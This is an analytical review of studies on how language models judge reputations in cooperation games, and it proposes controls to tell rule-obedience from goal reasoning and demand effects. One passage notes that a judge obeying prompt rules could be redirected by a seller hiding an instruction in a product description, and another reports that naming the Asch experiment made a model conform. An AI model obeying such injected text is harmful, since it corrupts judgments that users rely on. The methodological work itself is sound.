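Withholding in a mixed group means withholding from both a good recipient, which is wrong under Nice, and a bad recipient, which is allowed under Justice. The leading-eight prompt does not rank the two rules. A model could disapprove by giving priority to Nice, which has no exceptions for the actor's reputation, or just as well approve by giving priority to Justice.

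It could also judge the group as a whole. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an earlier model on this idea in *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*. A player regards the co-players as a good group if the share of good members among them is at least λ, and then applies one of the leading eight to the group as a single recipient. In a three-player game, a mixed group has one good and one bad co-player, so the share is one half. If λ is 0.5 or lower, the group is good and refusing it is bad. If λ is higher, the group is bad and a good player may refuse it. Both choices of λ extend the leading eight faithfully, but they give opposite answers for the entry on which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

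The simulations with that earlier model used groups of ten, drawn from a population of 60. Each observer held private opinions, saw a game with probability 0.9 and misread an action with probability 0.05. A moderate threshold sustained cooperation best, ahead of a strict one. Under a moderate threshold, one bad recipient did not necessarily lead to a refusal, which gave players some room to distinguish free riders from those who had refused for good reason.

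A threshold of 0.9 in these groups amounts to "one bad, halt". A player has nine co-players, and 0.9 × 9 is 8.1, so all nine must be good for the group to count as good. Wei and colleagues tested this threshold in populations divided equally among followers of one of the leading eight, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Under four of the eight, including simple standing and stern judging, the followers regarded more than 70 per cent of the unconditional defectors as good. This is partly because, if 20 of the 60 players always defect, only about 1.7 per cent of a follower's groups include no unconditional defector among the nine co-players. Followers therefore see nearly every group as bad and nearly every refusal to cooperate as justified, so a defector can regain a good reputation just by continuing to defect.

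This means that the right verdict in a mixed group depends on how many players are bad and whether observers agree on who is bad. It does not refute the 2026 theory, which assumes that defectors are rare and that everyone agrees on reputations. Neither of the enriched prompts nor the user prompt specifies these conditions, so a model that aims to sustain cooperation could reach either verdict, depending on what it assumes about them.

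The moral-information prompt creates another difficulty, because whether it permits a refusal to contribute depends on the player's aim. Suppose an observer thinks that a player is equally likely to be one of three types: a free rider who always withholds, a strict player who withholds if either co-player is bad, and a lenient player who withholds only if both are bad. When both co-players are bad, all three types withhold, so the chance that a refusal is a sanction is two in three. When only one is bad, the lenient player contributes, and the chance falls to one in two. An observer who approves only of refusals that are probably sanctions would therefore approve in the first case and be undecided in the second. This resembles the reported pattern, even though the observer has no special fondness for cooperation.

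### Is missing the principle a failure?

Wei and colleagues argue that even with moral background in the prompt, the models still strongly prefer cooperative actions and are reluctant to endorse punishment when free riding first appears. They warn that such models would be "overly forgiving" judges of reputation and could fail to prevent exploitation in the long run.

The practical part of this argument holds under the theory's assumptions. A new defector in a mostly good population is nearly always the only bad player in the group. A judge who approves of refusing to cooperate only when both co-players are bad will therefore condemn almost every refusal that could stop the defector early, and the defector profits from this whatever the judge's reasons were.

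It is less clear that the reason is a forgiving disposition. A judge who was forgiving in every case would continue to approve of helping two bad players and to condemn refusing them, but the models became stricter on both points. They mostly did not approve of a refusal that also hurts a good player, and an observer may object to that without being lenient toward free riders. Still, the paper's explanation could be partly right. Where the background leaves a case undecided, a model may fall back on its initial preference, and under the basic prompt both models preferred contributing in almost every case. Concern for the good co-player and a general preference for contributing would both produce the same low approval, so this entry alone cannot distinguish them.

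Calling the verdict a failure also assumes that the models could have worked out the right one. Wei and colleagues describe it as counterintuitive that the entries for two bad co-players do not determine stability, and they found the principle through an exhaustive computer search. The models received one case at a time, without the rule's other entries or the action rule that players follow, although stability is a property of the two complete rules together. Wei and colleagues did not test people on the cases, so "overly forgiving" compares the models with a theoretical optimum that human judges given the same prompt might well miss too.

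No set of written rules covers every case, so anyone who used a language model to judge reputations would have to rely on its judgment in the cases left out. The leading-eight prompt includes an explicit request to extrapolate in this way, and the moral-information prompt states the purpose that should guide the extrapolation. A capable judge might ask where free riding starts, notice that the first free riders appear one at a time, and conclude that refusals in mixed groups matter most. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did not reach this conclusion, so a user who needed it would have to supply the rule explicitly.

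The result is therefore a real shortcoming if the models' job is to protect a mostly good population with public reputations from its first defectors. But it is poor evidence that the models ignored or misunderstood the background, since a faithful reading of either prompt allows the verdict they usually gave.

Further tests could show which explanation is right. A tester could start with the short rationales that came with the labels and count how many of those for the mixed group mention harm to the good co-player and how many only praise contributing. A better test would change the game so that a player can withhold from the bad co-player while still benefiting the good one. If approval of withholding then rose sharply, the earlier disapproval was due to the harm to the good player. If it stayed low, the paper's explanation would gain support. A tester could also add the theory's missing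 assumptions to the moral-information prompt, namely that bad players are rare and that everyone agrees on who they are, without stating the rule. Approval of refusals in the mixed group should then rise if the models can derive the rule but had been assuming a different kind of society.

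## Adding one-sentence moral instructions in a two-player game

Pires and colleagues changed their prompts much less than Wei and colleagues did. They added a single sentence, chosen from a set of four, to their two-player cases and measured all four entries again. They conclude that such sentences can steer a model's judgments, particularly when the sentence states a goal. The sentences clearly steered three of the four models they tried, but there is little evidence for the claim about goals. The sentence with the clearest goal, to maximise cooperation, also made the models less willing to approve justified defection, whereas the moral-information prompt made GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more willing.

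### The four sentences

The added sentence comes between the question about the donor and the request to answer only "good" or "bad". For each sentence, Pires and colleagues built a new version of the full set of cases and ran it on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Instruction | What the model has to consider |
|---|---|
| Universalisation | What would happen to cooperation if everyone formed opinions by the model's own reasoning |
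| Empathising | What it would have done in the donor's situation |
| Signalling | Whether its opinion "clearly rewards cooperative behaviours and discourages non-cooperative behaviours" |
| Motivation | That its opinion can affect whether other people help in future, and that "our goal is to maximize cooperation" |

None of these sentences mentions bad recipients, so the model still has to decide whether refusing to help them supports or harms cooperation. The signalling sentence comes closest to settling this, because refusing help is non-cooperative whoever the recipient is. A model that took the sentence literally would therefore judge by image scoring.

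Empathising with the donor can give a model reason to condemn a refusal or to excuse it, depending on whether the model would have helped in the donor's place. Pires and colleagues interpret higher approval as a sign of empathy with the donor and lower approval as a lack of it, but they report no test of what the models would have done. A tester could ask the models whether they would help in the same cases, then check whether d_BD rises in those that would refuse a bad recipient.

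### Where universalisation comes from

Universalisation had already helped language-model agents manage a shared resource in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In one simulation, the agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches and discuss them, and then the remaining stock doubles, up to the limit. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If they take more, the stock shrinks, and below 5 tons it collapses. Most of the models exhausted the resource within about two months.

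Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents failed to foresee what would happen if all of them were greedy. People often judge an action in a social dilemma by asking what would happen if everybody did it, which philosophers and psychologists call universalisation. So the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory, telling it that if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount, the resource will shrink next month. Average survival time rose by 4 months, in simulations that last at most 12 months.

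Pires and colleagues adapted the idea for models that judge other people's actions instead of choosing their own. The sentence in the fishing simulation gives the consequence and the threshold, but their version leaves a model that judges donors to work out what would happen if everyone judged as it does. This omission may matter more than the change of role, because the fishing agents were bad at predicting consequences. The models that calculated the sustainable catch more accurately in a separate test by Piatti and colleagues also kept the resource going longer. The fishing result is therefore weak evidence that an open question will improve a model's judgments.

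Some models did not benefit even when the prompt supplied the answer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found no improvement in the fishing simulation for the Llama 2 models or for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is also the model whose judgments changed least.

### How the four models responded

These are the entries for bad recipients that Pires and colleagues measured, along with Llama's entry for helping a good one.

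| Entry and model | No instruction | Universalisation | Empathising | Signalling | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_BC, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.620 | 0.466 | 0.612 | 0.641 | 0.869 |
| d_BC, Phi-4 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| d_BC, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.614 | 0.006 | 0.310 | 0.318 | 0.828 |
| d_BC, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| d_BD, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.699 | 0.432 | 0.677 | 0.297 | 0.443 |
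| d_BD, Phi-4 | 0.529 | 0.470 | 0.844 | 0.367 | 0.482 |
| d_BD, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| d_BD, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.136 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| d_GC, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.847 | 0.018 | 0.425 | 0.589 | 0.767 |

The other three models approved of helping a good recipient in every condition, and no model's d_GD moved by more than 0.048.

Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to every instruction except empathising. Under motivation, its approval of helping a bad recipient rose by 0.249 and its approval of refusing one fell by 0.256, so its nearest rule changed from simple standing to image scoring. Signalling reduced its approval of refusals more, by 0.402. Pires and colleagues say that all the models stay in the same region of rules. By the straight-line distance used earlier for the baselines, however, every model except Qwen changes its nearest rule under three of the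 four instructions, though Phi-4 does so only narrowly.

Only the empathising instruction produced a large shift in Phi-4, raising its d_BD by 0.315. Missing answers may have contributed to this, since Phi-4 often declined to judge. Ignoring missing answers, Phi-4 at baseline approved of about 53 of every 100 refusals to help a bad recipient and disapproved of 47. If the added sentence had led it to decline to judge 37 of those 47 cases and changed nothing else, the reported d_BD would still have risen to 0.84. The shift could therefore in principle include no new approvals, and ruling that out requires the raw answers.

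Llama 3.1 8B changed the most in the experiment. Under universalisation, its approval of helping a good recipient (d_GC) fell from 0.847 to 0.018, and it called nearly every donor bad, whatever the donor had done. Empathising had a weaker effect of the same kind, lowering d_GC to 0.425. Pires and colleagues call the universalisation result a possible vulnerability. They also describe it as a move towards shunning, which is true only of d_BC and d_BD, the two entries in which the named rules differ. Unlike shunning, a rule that calls everyone bad gives donors no reason to help anyone. The two rules look the same on d_BC and d_BD, so a tester who measured only those entries would miss this failure.

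Qwen 2.5 7B's d_BC stayed at or near 1. Its d_BD fell by only 0.053 to 0.070, though that is up to a third of the refusals it previously approved. The fall was almost the same for four sentences with quite different content. All four begin with "Consider", so perhaps any request to consider something makes this model slightly stricter. A control sentence with no moral content, such as a request to consider the situation carefully, would show how much of the shift comes from the moral part.

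### Whether goals make the effect more general

Pires and colleagues classify motivation and signalling as instructions with a goal, and report that these two work similarly across models. They say the effects of universalisation and empathising depend on the model.

The results only partly support this division for refusals to help a bad recipient. Approval fell in all four models under motivation and signalling, but also under universalisation. Under empathising, it fell slightly in three models but not in Phi-4.

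The models' judgments of people who help bad recipients fit the division less well. Motivation raised approval in Gemini and Llama, the two models that had room to rise. Universalisation, which supposedly has no goal, lowered approval in all four models, though by only 0.001 in Phi-4 and Qwen, or about 11 cases in 10,800. Signalling, which is goal-directed, raised approval by 0.021 in Gemini but lowered it by 0.296 in Llama.

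A user who wants a particular rule could reasonably object that the rule a model moves towards matters more than the sign of the shift. Universalisation moved Gemini and Llama towards shunning but Phi-4 and Qwen towards image scoring. This difference is real, because Phi-4 and Qwen started at 1.000 and had plenty of room to fall. But signalling also fails the stricter test of moving every model towards the same rule, since it moved Gemini towards image scoring and Llama towards shunning. Only motivation brought all four models closer to image scoring, and one successful sentence doesn't show that goals in general make instructions more reliable.

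The four instructions can also be divided by whether they mention cooperation. Universalisation, signalling and motivation all do, and all three lowered approval of refusals in every model. Empathising, which does not, produced the only rise. The word itself may have been enough to make refusing look worse. This is a guess based on four sentences, but it would be easy to test by rewriting universalisation without the word, so that the model considers what would happen "to the community".

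The average shifts that Pires and colleagues print below the rows are a poor basis for any of these comparisons. Five of the sixteen averages agree with the rows to three decimals and ten are off by less than 0.01. The remaining one, for signalling on d_BC, is printed as −0.144, but the four rows give

(0.021 + 0 − 0.296 + 0) / 4 = −0.069,

and that fall comes entirely from Llama. A mistyped digit might explain the gap, because the average would be −0.144 if Gemini's entry were 0.341 instead of 0.641. The printed shift of +0.021 fits 0.641, however, and the small mismatches elsewhere suggest that the averages may come from a slightly different set of answers. The digit matters, since with 0.341 signalling would no longer have split Gemini and Llama. Universalisation would still be as consistent in direction as the two instructions with a goal.

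Pires and colleagues suggest that a stated goal helps a model organise its reasoning, much as chain-of-thought prompting does by having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. But the prompt here ends with an instruction to answer in a single word, so a model that follows it cannot write any steps. A tester could check whether reasoning matters by having the same models write a paragraph before giving a verdict.

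### Two goals with opposite effects

The motivation instruction and the moral-information prompt both tell the model to promote cooperation. With the motivation instruction, all four models approved fewer refusals to help a bad recipient, and the two that could approve more help did so. With the moral-information prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead approved more refusals and less help when both co-players were bad.

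Both responses are sensible readings of the goal. A judge who wants as much helping as possible might praise every helper and blame everyone who refuses, while one who worries about defectors might want good players to stop helping them, and must then protect the reputations of players who refuse defectors. We need to explain why the models' judgments followed the first reading in one experiment and the second in the other.

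The most obvious candidate explanation is that the moral-information prompt permits some refusals as sanctions and includes a warning against automatically approving cooperation, while the motivation sentence does neither. The wording of the system and user prompts also matches closely. The system prompt includes the statement that a sanction "can be acceptable", and the user prompt ends with "Is this action acceptable?" A model could connect the two phrases without assessing cooperation.

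The moral-information prompt also says to deter free riding and sets the goal of sustaining cooperation "over time". The motivation sentence doesn't mention exploitation, and "maximize" may suggest giving as much help as possible right now. Still, telling a model to discourage defection is probably not enough to make it approve of sanctions. The signalling instruction tells models to discourage non-cooperative behaviour, yet approval of refusals fell in all four models. That instruction lacks the distinction Wei and colleagues draw between a principled sanction and opportunistic free riding, which may be what matters.

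The two experiments also used different models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are newer and more capable than the four models in the two-player experiment, and they reason before answering by default. They may be better at inferring that approving of all help lets defectors prosper. Gemini is the only model family in both experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro moved in opposite directions, but they also received different prompts and cases.

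A goal could have a different effect in the two-player game, where a named person may need money to eat and turning that person away looks callous even if he or she has behaved badly before. Refusals in the abstract three-player cases are less likely to look callous. The effect could also depend on whether the model is judging a person or an action. A model told that its opinion will influence others might call a donor bad to deter others from refusing, while still rating the refusal itself as acceptable.

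The models' starting points may explain some of the contrast. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro began close to image scoring, with little room to approve fewer refusals or more help, so almost any large shift had to be towards sanctions. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Phi-4 approved more than half of refusals at baseline and had room to move either way. But limited range can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen began at 0.206, with far more room above than below, and still moved down under every instruction.

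The existing data cannot separate these causes. Permission, free riding, model generation, game and question are five factors, and with two settings each they give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The comparison between motivation and the moral-information prompt covers two combinations that differ in all five factors, so any one factor, or several together, could have reversed the effect.

A much smaller experiment would narrow down the possible explanations. A tester could keep the two-player cases and the question about the donor, and give every model four versions of the prompt: no addition, the motivation sentence, a sentence permitting sanctions, and both sentences. The test should include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose weights are public. If the effect depends on permission, d_BD should fall with the motivation sentence alone and rise when the permission sentence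 is added, in both old and new models. If it depends on model generation, the motivation sentence alone should raise d_BD in the newer models and lower it in the older ones. If d_BD falls in every model even with the permission sentence included, the tester should next examine the game, the question and the missing mention of free riding.

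## Telling a changed judgment from an obeyed instruction

The moral-information prompt includes the statement that withholding from bad players "can be acceptable", and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approve of such refusals more often when they receive that prompt. The prompt may have changed how the models judge refusals, or the models may just be repeating the answer it contains.

At least three explanations fit the result. The model may obey a rule stated in the prompt, in which case it would obey the opposite rule just as readily. It may reason from a stated goal, working out which verdicts serve that goal, including verdicts the prompt doesn't mention. Or it may treat the prompt as a test and give the answer it guesses the experimenter wants. Psychologists call this a demand effect when human participants do it.

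Haas and colleagues (2026) raised a broader version of this difficulty, the "facsimile problem". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an evaluator cannot easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds that tests that score only whether answers are acceptable are especially vulnerable to this problem. The version here is easier to investigate because the suspected source is a paragraph in the prompt, which a tester can rewrite much more easily than a training set.

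### What each control rules out

The simplest control replaces the moral background with irrelevant text of the same length, such as a paragraph about measuring rainfall. If the entries move just as far, the moral content had no effect. Reading alone can change a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models long political texts and then repeated a set of survey questions. The models changed between 6.7 per cent (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2 per cent (Grok 4) of their stated positions, although no one was arguing with them. Those texts were political and up to 80,000 words long, so the result doesn't show that a neutral paragraph would have any effect, which the control would measure directly.

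Next, the tester restores the moral text and reverses its rule. A model that reacts only to the topic of punishment should shift the same way under both versions, while an obedient model should shift in opposite directions. Nice is a better rule to reverse than Justice, the rule that approves of sanctions. Under the basic prompt, both models already disapprove of nearly all withholding, so reversing Justice can barely lower their approval. They normally approve of players who contribute to two good co-players, so their approval has plenty of room to fall when the reversed Nice rule calls for disapproval.

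If the verdicts don't change, the model may have rejected the reversed rule or missed the reversal. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of moral scenarios while keeping the wording similar. People changed their ratings, but the models tended to give nearly the same ratings as before. A tester should therefore also ask the model to restate the rule.

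Two further controls each keep only part of the moral-information prompt. The first keeps the goal and removes the permission. The tester also has to delete the warning against always approving cooperation, because it hints at the same answer. No sentence in the prompt then approves of a refusal, so this control shows the effect of the goal alone. The goal might even lower approval of refusals, as the motivation sentence did in the two-player experiment. The second control keeps the permission and removes the goal, to show how much of the shift occurs without a goal.

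Leaving some entries out of the prompt tests whether a change carries over to them. The leading-eight prompt partly does this, but the shifts on the two entries it leaves open could come from greater strictness towards bad players in general. A better test uses an entry where strictness and the goal lead to different judgments, such as a bad player who contributes to two good co-players. Strictness lowers approval there, while all of the "successful 128" rules require approval because bad players need a way to recover. The tester has to leave Nice out of the prompt because it covers this case.

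The basic prompt also makes transfer easier by listing status and costs as things to consider. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) warns that tests that highlight the morally relevant features may overestimate moral reasoning, because finding those features is part of the skill. A harder version would mention the players' reputations alongside irrelevant details, such as their jobs and home towns.

Varying the synergy factor R provides another control. A model that reasons from a goal should consider whether cooperation is beneficial, which a model that merely obeys has no reason to do. All 128 successful pairs are stable at R = 1.1, 1.5 and 2, so even a goal-directed model can correctly give the same verdicts at all three values. The test therefore needs values of R below 1 or above 3, where the three-player game is no longer a social dilemma.

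| R | Contributor's net result per unit paid | Gain to each co-player | Net result for each player if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 3.3 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 2.30 |

At R = 0.9, contributing makes the group poorer, so a model that judges actions by whether they make players better off should stop condemning people who withhold, even from two good co-players. At R = 3.3, contributors get back more than they put in, so nobody gains by free riding. Sanctions then have no purpose, and approval of refusals in a mixed group should fall.

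The prompt that Wei and colleagues published needs three changes before this test can work. The tester should delete the instruction that numbers "do not by themselves decide acceptability" and add the formula for sharing the pool, which the prompt doesn't explain. The tester should also replace the first aim in the moral-information version, "stable mutual contribution over time", with a goal based on the players' earnings, because a model could faithfully pursue the current aim even when contributions destroy value.

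An unusual value of R also needs an explanation in the prompt. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026), GPT-4o played a shopper and tended not to buy a product priced at zero, writing in its reasoning that the price might be an error. Once the researchers explained the context, it treated the product as free. A model could similarly mistake R = 0.9 for a misprint unless the prompt states that the pool shrinks.

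### Guessed purposes

These controls do not distinguish a model that guesses what the study is looking for from one that obeys an instruction, since both will often give the same answer. To tell them apart, a tester has to vary what the prompt reveals about the study.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with classic psychology experiments. One was Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of a line. Bose had five scripted participants give the wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model replied. The system prompt either named the Asch experiment or described an ordinary group task.

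gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed the majority in none of 120 trials when the prompt hid the experiment, and in 83.3 per cent of trials when the prompt named it. In a version with strings of invented symbols instead of lines, the rate rose from zero to 39.2 per cent. Two Llama models stayed below 1 per cent throughout, so the effect of naming the experiment depends on the model. It also depends on the experiment, since naming a study of the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, didn't make gpt-oss-120B show that tendency.

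Bose points out that the experiment's name may work as an instruction, because a model that reads "conformity" might take it as a request to conform. The results show that a few words about purpose can create an effect, but they don't fully separate guessing from obedience. Giving the model the name of the wrong experiment would help separate the two. Bose proposes this test but has not run it.

Both enriched prompts in the three-player experiment hint at a research purpose, since one mentions studying assessment rules and the other names the leading eight. These hints could cause part of the shift in judgments under either prompt. A tester can remove them and then write two new versions, one saying that the study tests whether AI judges are too lenient and the other that it tests whether they are too harsh. Neither statement gives a rule for judging the case, so if the verdicts differ between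 the versions, the model is responding to the stated purpose.

### A design with eight prompts

A factorial design tests every combination of a goal, a rule and a permission, so it can detect effects that appear only when two of them occur together. Testing them one at a time would miss those effects. Each component is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts. Judging twelve entries under each prompt takes 8 × 12 = 96 judgments per model, or 4,800 with 50 repeats. Wei and colleagues' three prompts correspond roughly to three of the eight: no component, the rule alone, and the goal with the permission.

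The design is more informative if each component points to a different entry.

| Component | Possible sentence | Where it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Choose verdicts that would leave players best off over many rounds if every observer used them | A good player withholds from a mixed group: approval rises |
| Rule | Disapprove if a good player contributes when both co-players are bad | That contribution: approval falls |
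| Permission | A good player may withhold when both co-players are bad | That refusal: approval rises |

Judging by the results under the basic prompt, all three entries can still move in the expected direction. All eight prompts should also include the theory's assumptions that bad players are rare and that everyone agrees on who they are. Neutral text of the same length replaces any component that a prompt leaves out.

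For any entry, the average effect of the permission is the mean of four differences, each between two prompts that are identical except for the permission. With 50 answers per prompt, this compares 200 answers with 200. To see whether the goal changes the effect of the permission, the tester calculates an interaction:

(y_both − y_goal) − (y_permission − y_neither),

where each y is the share of approvals under the prompt with those components, and the rule is either absent from all four prompts or present in all four.

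Suppose a model approves of a good player's refusal to help two bad co-players in 5 per cent of answers when the prompt contains neither the permission nor the goal, and in 70 per cent when it contains both. Comparing only those two prompts gives a shift of 0.65 but doesn't show which component caused it. If the permission alone also produces 70 per cent and the goal alone 5 per cent, the permission accounts for the whole shift. If those results are reversed, the goal does. If each alone produces 10 per cent, the interaction is (0.70 − 0.10) − (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.55, which would mean that the permission affects the model's answers mainly when the prompt also contains the goal.

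Together with the other controls, the design gives each account a different pattern of predictions.

| Test | Obeying a stated rule | Reasoning from a stated goal | Guessing the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | No shift | No shift | No shift |
| Rule reversed | Verdict reverses | Weaker reversal if the rule conflicts with the goal | Verdict follows the rule that the study seems to favour |
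| Goal alone | No shift | Shift in the mixed group | Shift towards whatever the goal seems to favour |
| Permission alone | Shift in the entry it names | Little shift | Shift, perhaps in other entries too |
| Unstated entries | No shift | Shift where the verdict affects earnings | Shift in the general direction of the text |
| R = 0.9, 2 and 3.3 | Same verdicts | Verdicts follow the payoffs | Same verdicts, unless R looks like the point of the study |
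| Opposite purposes stated | No difference | No difference | Verdicts differ |

A real model may obey on some entries and reason on others, so the tester should read the table entry by entry. The column for goal reasoning also assumes that the model reasons well. If a model tried to serve the goal but could not work out how, it would look much like one that ignored the goal. To check for this, the tester can ask the model which verdicts would reduce a defector's earnings.

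### When the added text changes the assumed facts

A model can infer new facts about a case from moral background that is meant to leave the case unchanged. For example, a sentence permitting sanctions might suggest that exploitation is common among the players. The model could then approve more refusals because it assumes exploitation is more common, with no change in its moral view.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this kind of confounding in simulated shopping. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 products, and varied only the price, from zero to twice the usual level. Demand fell as the price rose in a survey of about 1,000 people, but in the model's answers it first rose and then fell. When they had the model fill in details the prompt left out, a higher price in the prompt led to a higher price at the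 last purchase, more expensive competing products and a later expiry date.

The same method works for reputation games. Under each prompt, the tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "Of 100 players in this population, ___ are free riders." If the number is higher when the prompt includes the permission, part of the shift in approval may come from the model assuming there are more free riders.

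Stating the number in every prompt would hold it constant but could also give it too much weight. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing product, the simulated customers, unlike real shoppers, always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never bought it if it cost more. It is therefore worth measuring the shift with and without the stated number.

Gui and Toubia's remedy, telling the model how the experiment works, improved its predictions of human choices. Bose's results are a reason for caution if a tester wants the model's own verdicts, because revealing the experiment can also create the effect.

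### Role prompts and matching play

In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) tested whether GPT models could play like the altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish people described to them. The models had to work out the moves from the descriptions. The experiment used three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, all released in 2023, so the results come from models several generations behind the current ones.

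The roles included a "selfless philanthropist" and a "ruthless equities trader", and no description mentioned the payoffs. A control group had a neutral role or none. In the dictator game, the player decides how much of a sum of money to give away. The prisoner's dilemma lasted six rounds.

| Role | Average share given in the dictator game | Average share of cooperative moves in the prisoner's dilemma |
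|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Competitive | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The order matches the roles in both games. Of Phelps and Russell's ten hypotheses, three held, four held in part and three failed.

Selfish players cooperated much more in the repeated game than they gave in the single one. Their average rose by 0.36, but the control group's rose by 0.38. The increase can therefore be explained without assuming that selfish players saw a profit in cooperating with someone who would return the favour.

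The partners in the prisoner's dilemma provide a sharper test. Some defected in the first round and then copied the player's previous move, while others always defected. Each round paid the player $5 for mutual cooperation, $3 for mutual defection, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Over six rounds against a copying partner, a player who always cooperates earns 0 + 5 × 5 = $25, and one who always defects earns 6 × 3 = $18. Against a partner who always defects, a player who always cooperates earns nothing.

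A selfish player who noticed how the partners differed should have cooperated more with the copying partner, but none of the three model versions showed a statistically significant difference in cooperation. This suggests that the models picked up the tone of the role without working out what the role's interests required. The evidence is modest, because the models didn't know the partner's strategy and had only six rounds to discover it.

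### Why a short rationale does not settle the matter

The short rationales that Wei and colleagues collected with the labels could fit any of the three accounts. Suppose a model approves of a refusal and writes, "Sanction is justified because withholding from bad-status players deters exploitation." An obedient model could assemble this sentence from the prompt's words. A model that had reasoned from the goal could write it as a summary of its reasoning, and one that had guessed the purpose of the test could write it to please the tester.

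Explanations can also leave out what influenced the verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's written reasoning can justify a bias planted in the prompt without mentioning it. A model influenced by the words "can be acceptable" might likewise explain its verdict only in terms of deterrence.

Models' explanations also don't always vary with the case. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' moral explanations by stage of reasoning and found that each model's mix of stages was almost the same across six dilemmas and three types of prompt. The paper proposes that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". That remains a hypothesis, but explanations that barely change between prompts can't show which part of a prompt produced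 a verdict.

Rationales are more useful as predictions to test. If a model cites the benefit to the group, its verdicts should change when R falls below 1. If it cites deterrence, approval of refusals should drop at R = 3.3, where there is no free riding to deter. A rationale can also suggest that a model did not misread the question. In Bose's experiment, gpt-oss-120B sometimes stated the correct length of the line and then gave the majority's answer.

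Even a complete set of controls shows only which parts of the prompt affect a verdict. *Representation Without Control* (2026), which studies whether models treat paper losses differently from losses an investor has already taken, argues that prompting alone is weak evidence that a model reasons with a given concept.

### When obedience is enough

Someone who only wants to steer a judge wants it to obey. The operator of an online marketplace who wants "one bad, halt" can write the rule into the prompt, check that the model applies it, and correct mistakes by editing a sentence. A model that reasoned from a goal might reach a different verdict and be harder to correct. Phelps and Russell make a similar argument about research, that it is acceptable to study how GPT behaves without probing its "mind".

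Pires and colleagues claim that short instructions can steer judgments. A reliable shift in judgments is enough to support that claim, even if the model is only obeying an instruction. The claim that moral background helps models understand cooperation requires more evidence, which the existing comparisons don't provide.

The operator still needs some of the controls. A judge that obeys a reversed rule as readily as the original will also obey anyone else who can insert text into the prompt, such as a seller who hides an instruction in a product description. A shift that depends on guessing the purpose of a study might disappear in a working product, where nothing resembles an experiment. And a judge that only obeys the rule has nothing to follow in cases the rule doesn't cover. The operator should test the reversed rule, the opposite purposes and likely cases that the rule doesn't cover,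 but can skip the separate tests of goal and permission and the changes to R.

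## Testing the effect across prompt wordings

The controls in the previous section change the content of the moral background. A tester also needs to change the wording while keeping the content fixed, because a shift measured with a single wording could be an accident of phrasing. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt described both copies as strategic players who want to maximise their payoff. Changing that description from plain prose to a bulleted list with the same meaning lowered their cooperation rate by 76 percentage points.

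Wei et al. and Pires et al. report only one wording of each moral background, so we can't tell from their results whether the shifts come from the ideas or from the wording.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Wei and colleagues asked each model each question 50 times in the same words, at a reported temperature of 0. If that setting removed all chance, the 50 answers would be identical and the last 49 would add no information. But approval seems to have risen and fallen gradually, which suggests that some answers varied. Small differences in how a provider's computers process a request can cause this even at temperature 0. A synergy factor that differed between runs could also cause it.

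A third possibility is that the temperature setting had no effect. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and some providers don't accept a temperature setting for models that do. Anyone repeating the experiment should look up the exact model version in OpenAI's documentation and confirm that the service accepted the value.

At any temperature, 50 runs of one prompt test only one wording. If a model approves of a refusal under half of all reasonable wordings and disapproves under the other half, but always gives the same answer to the same wording, a tester who repeats one wording 50 times will record either 50 approvals or none, and the result will look certain. Trying 50 wordings once each would produce about 25 approvals.

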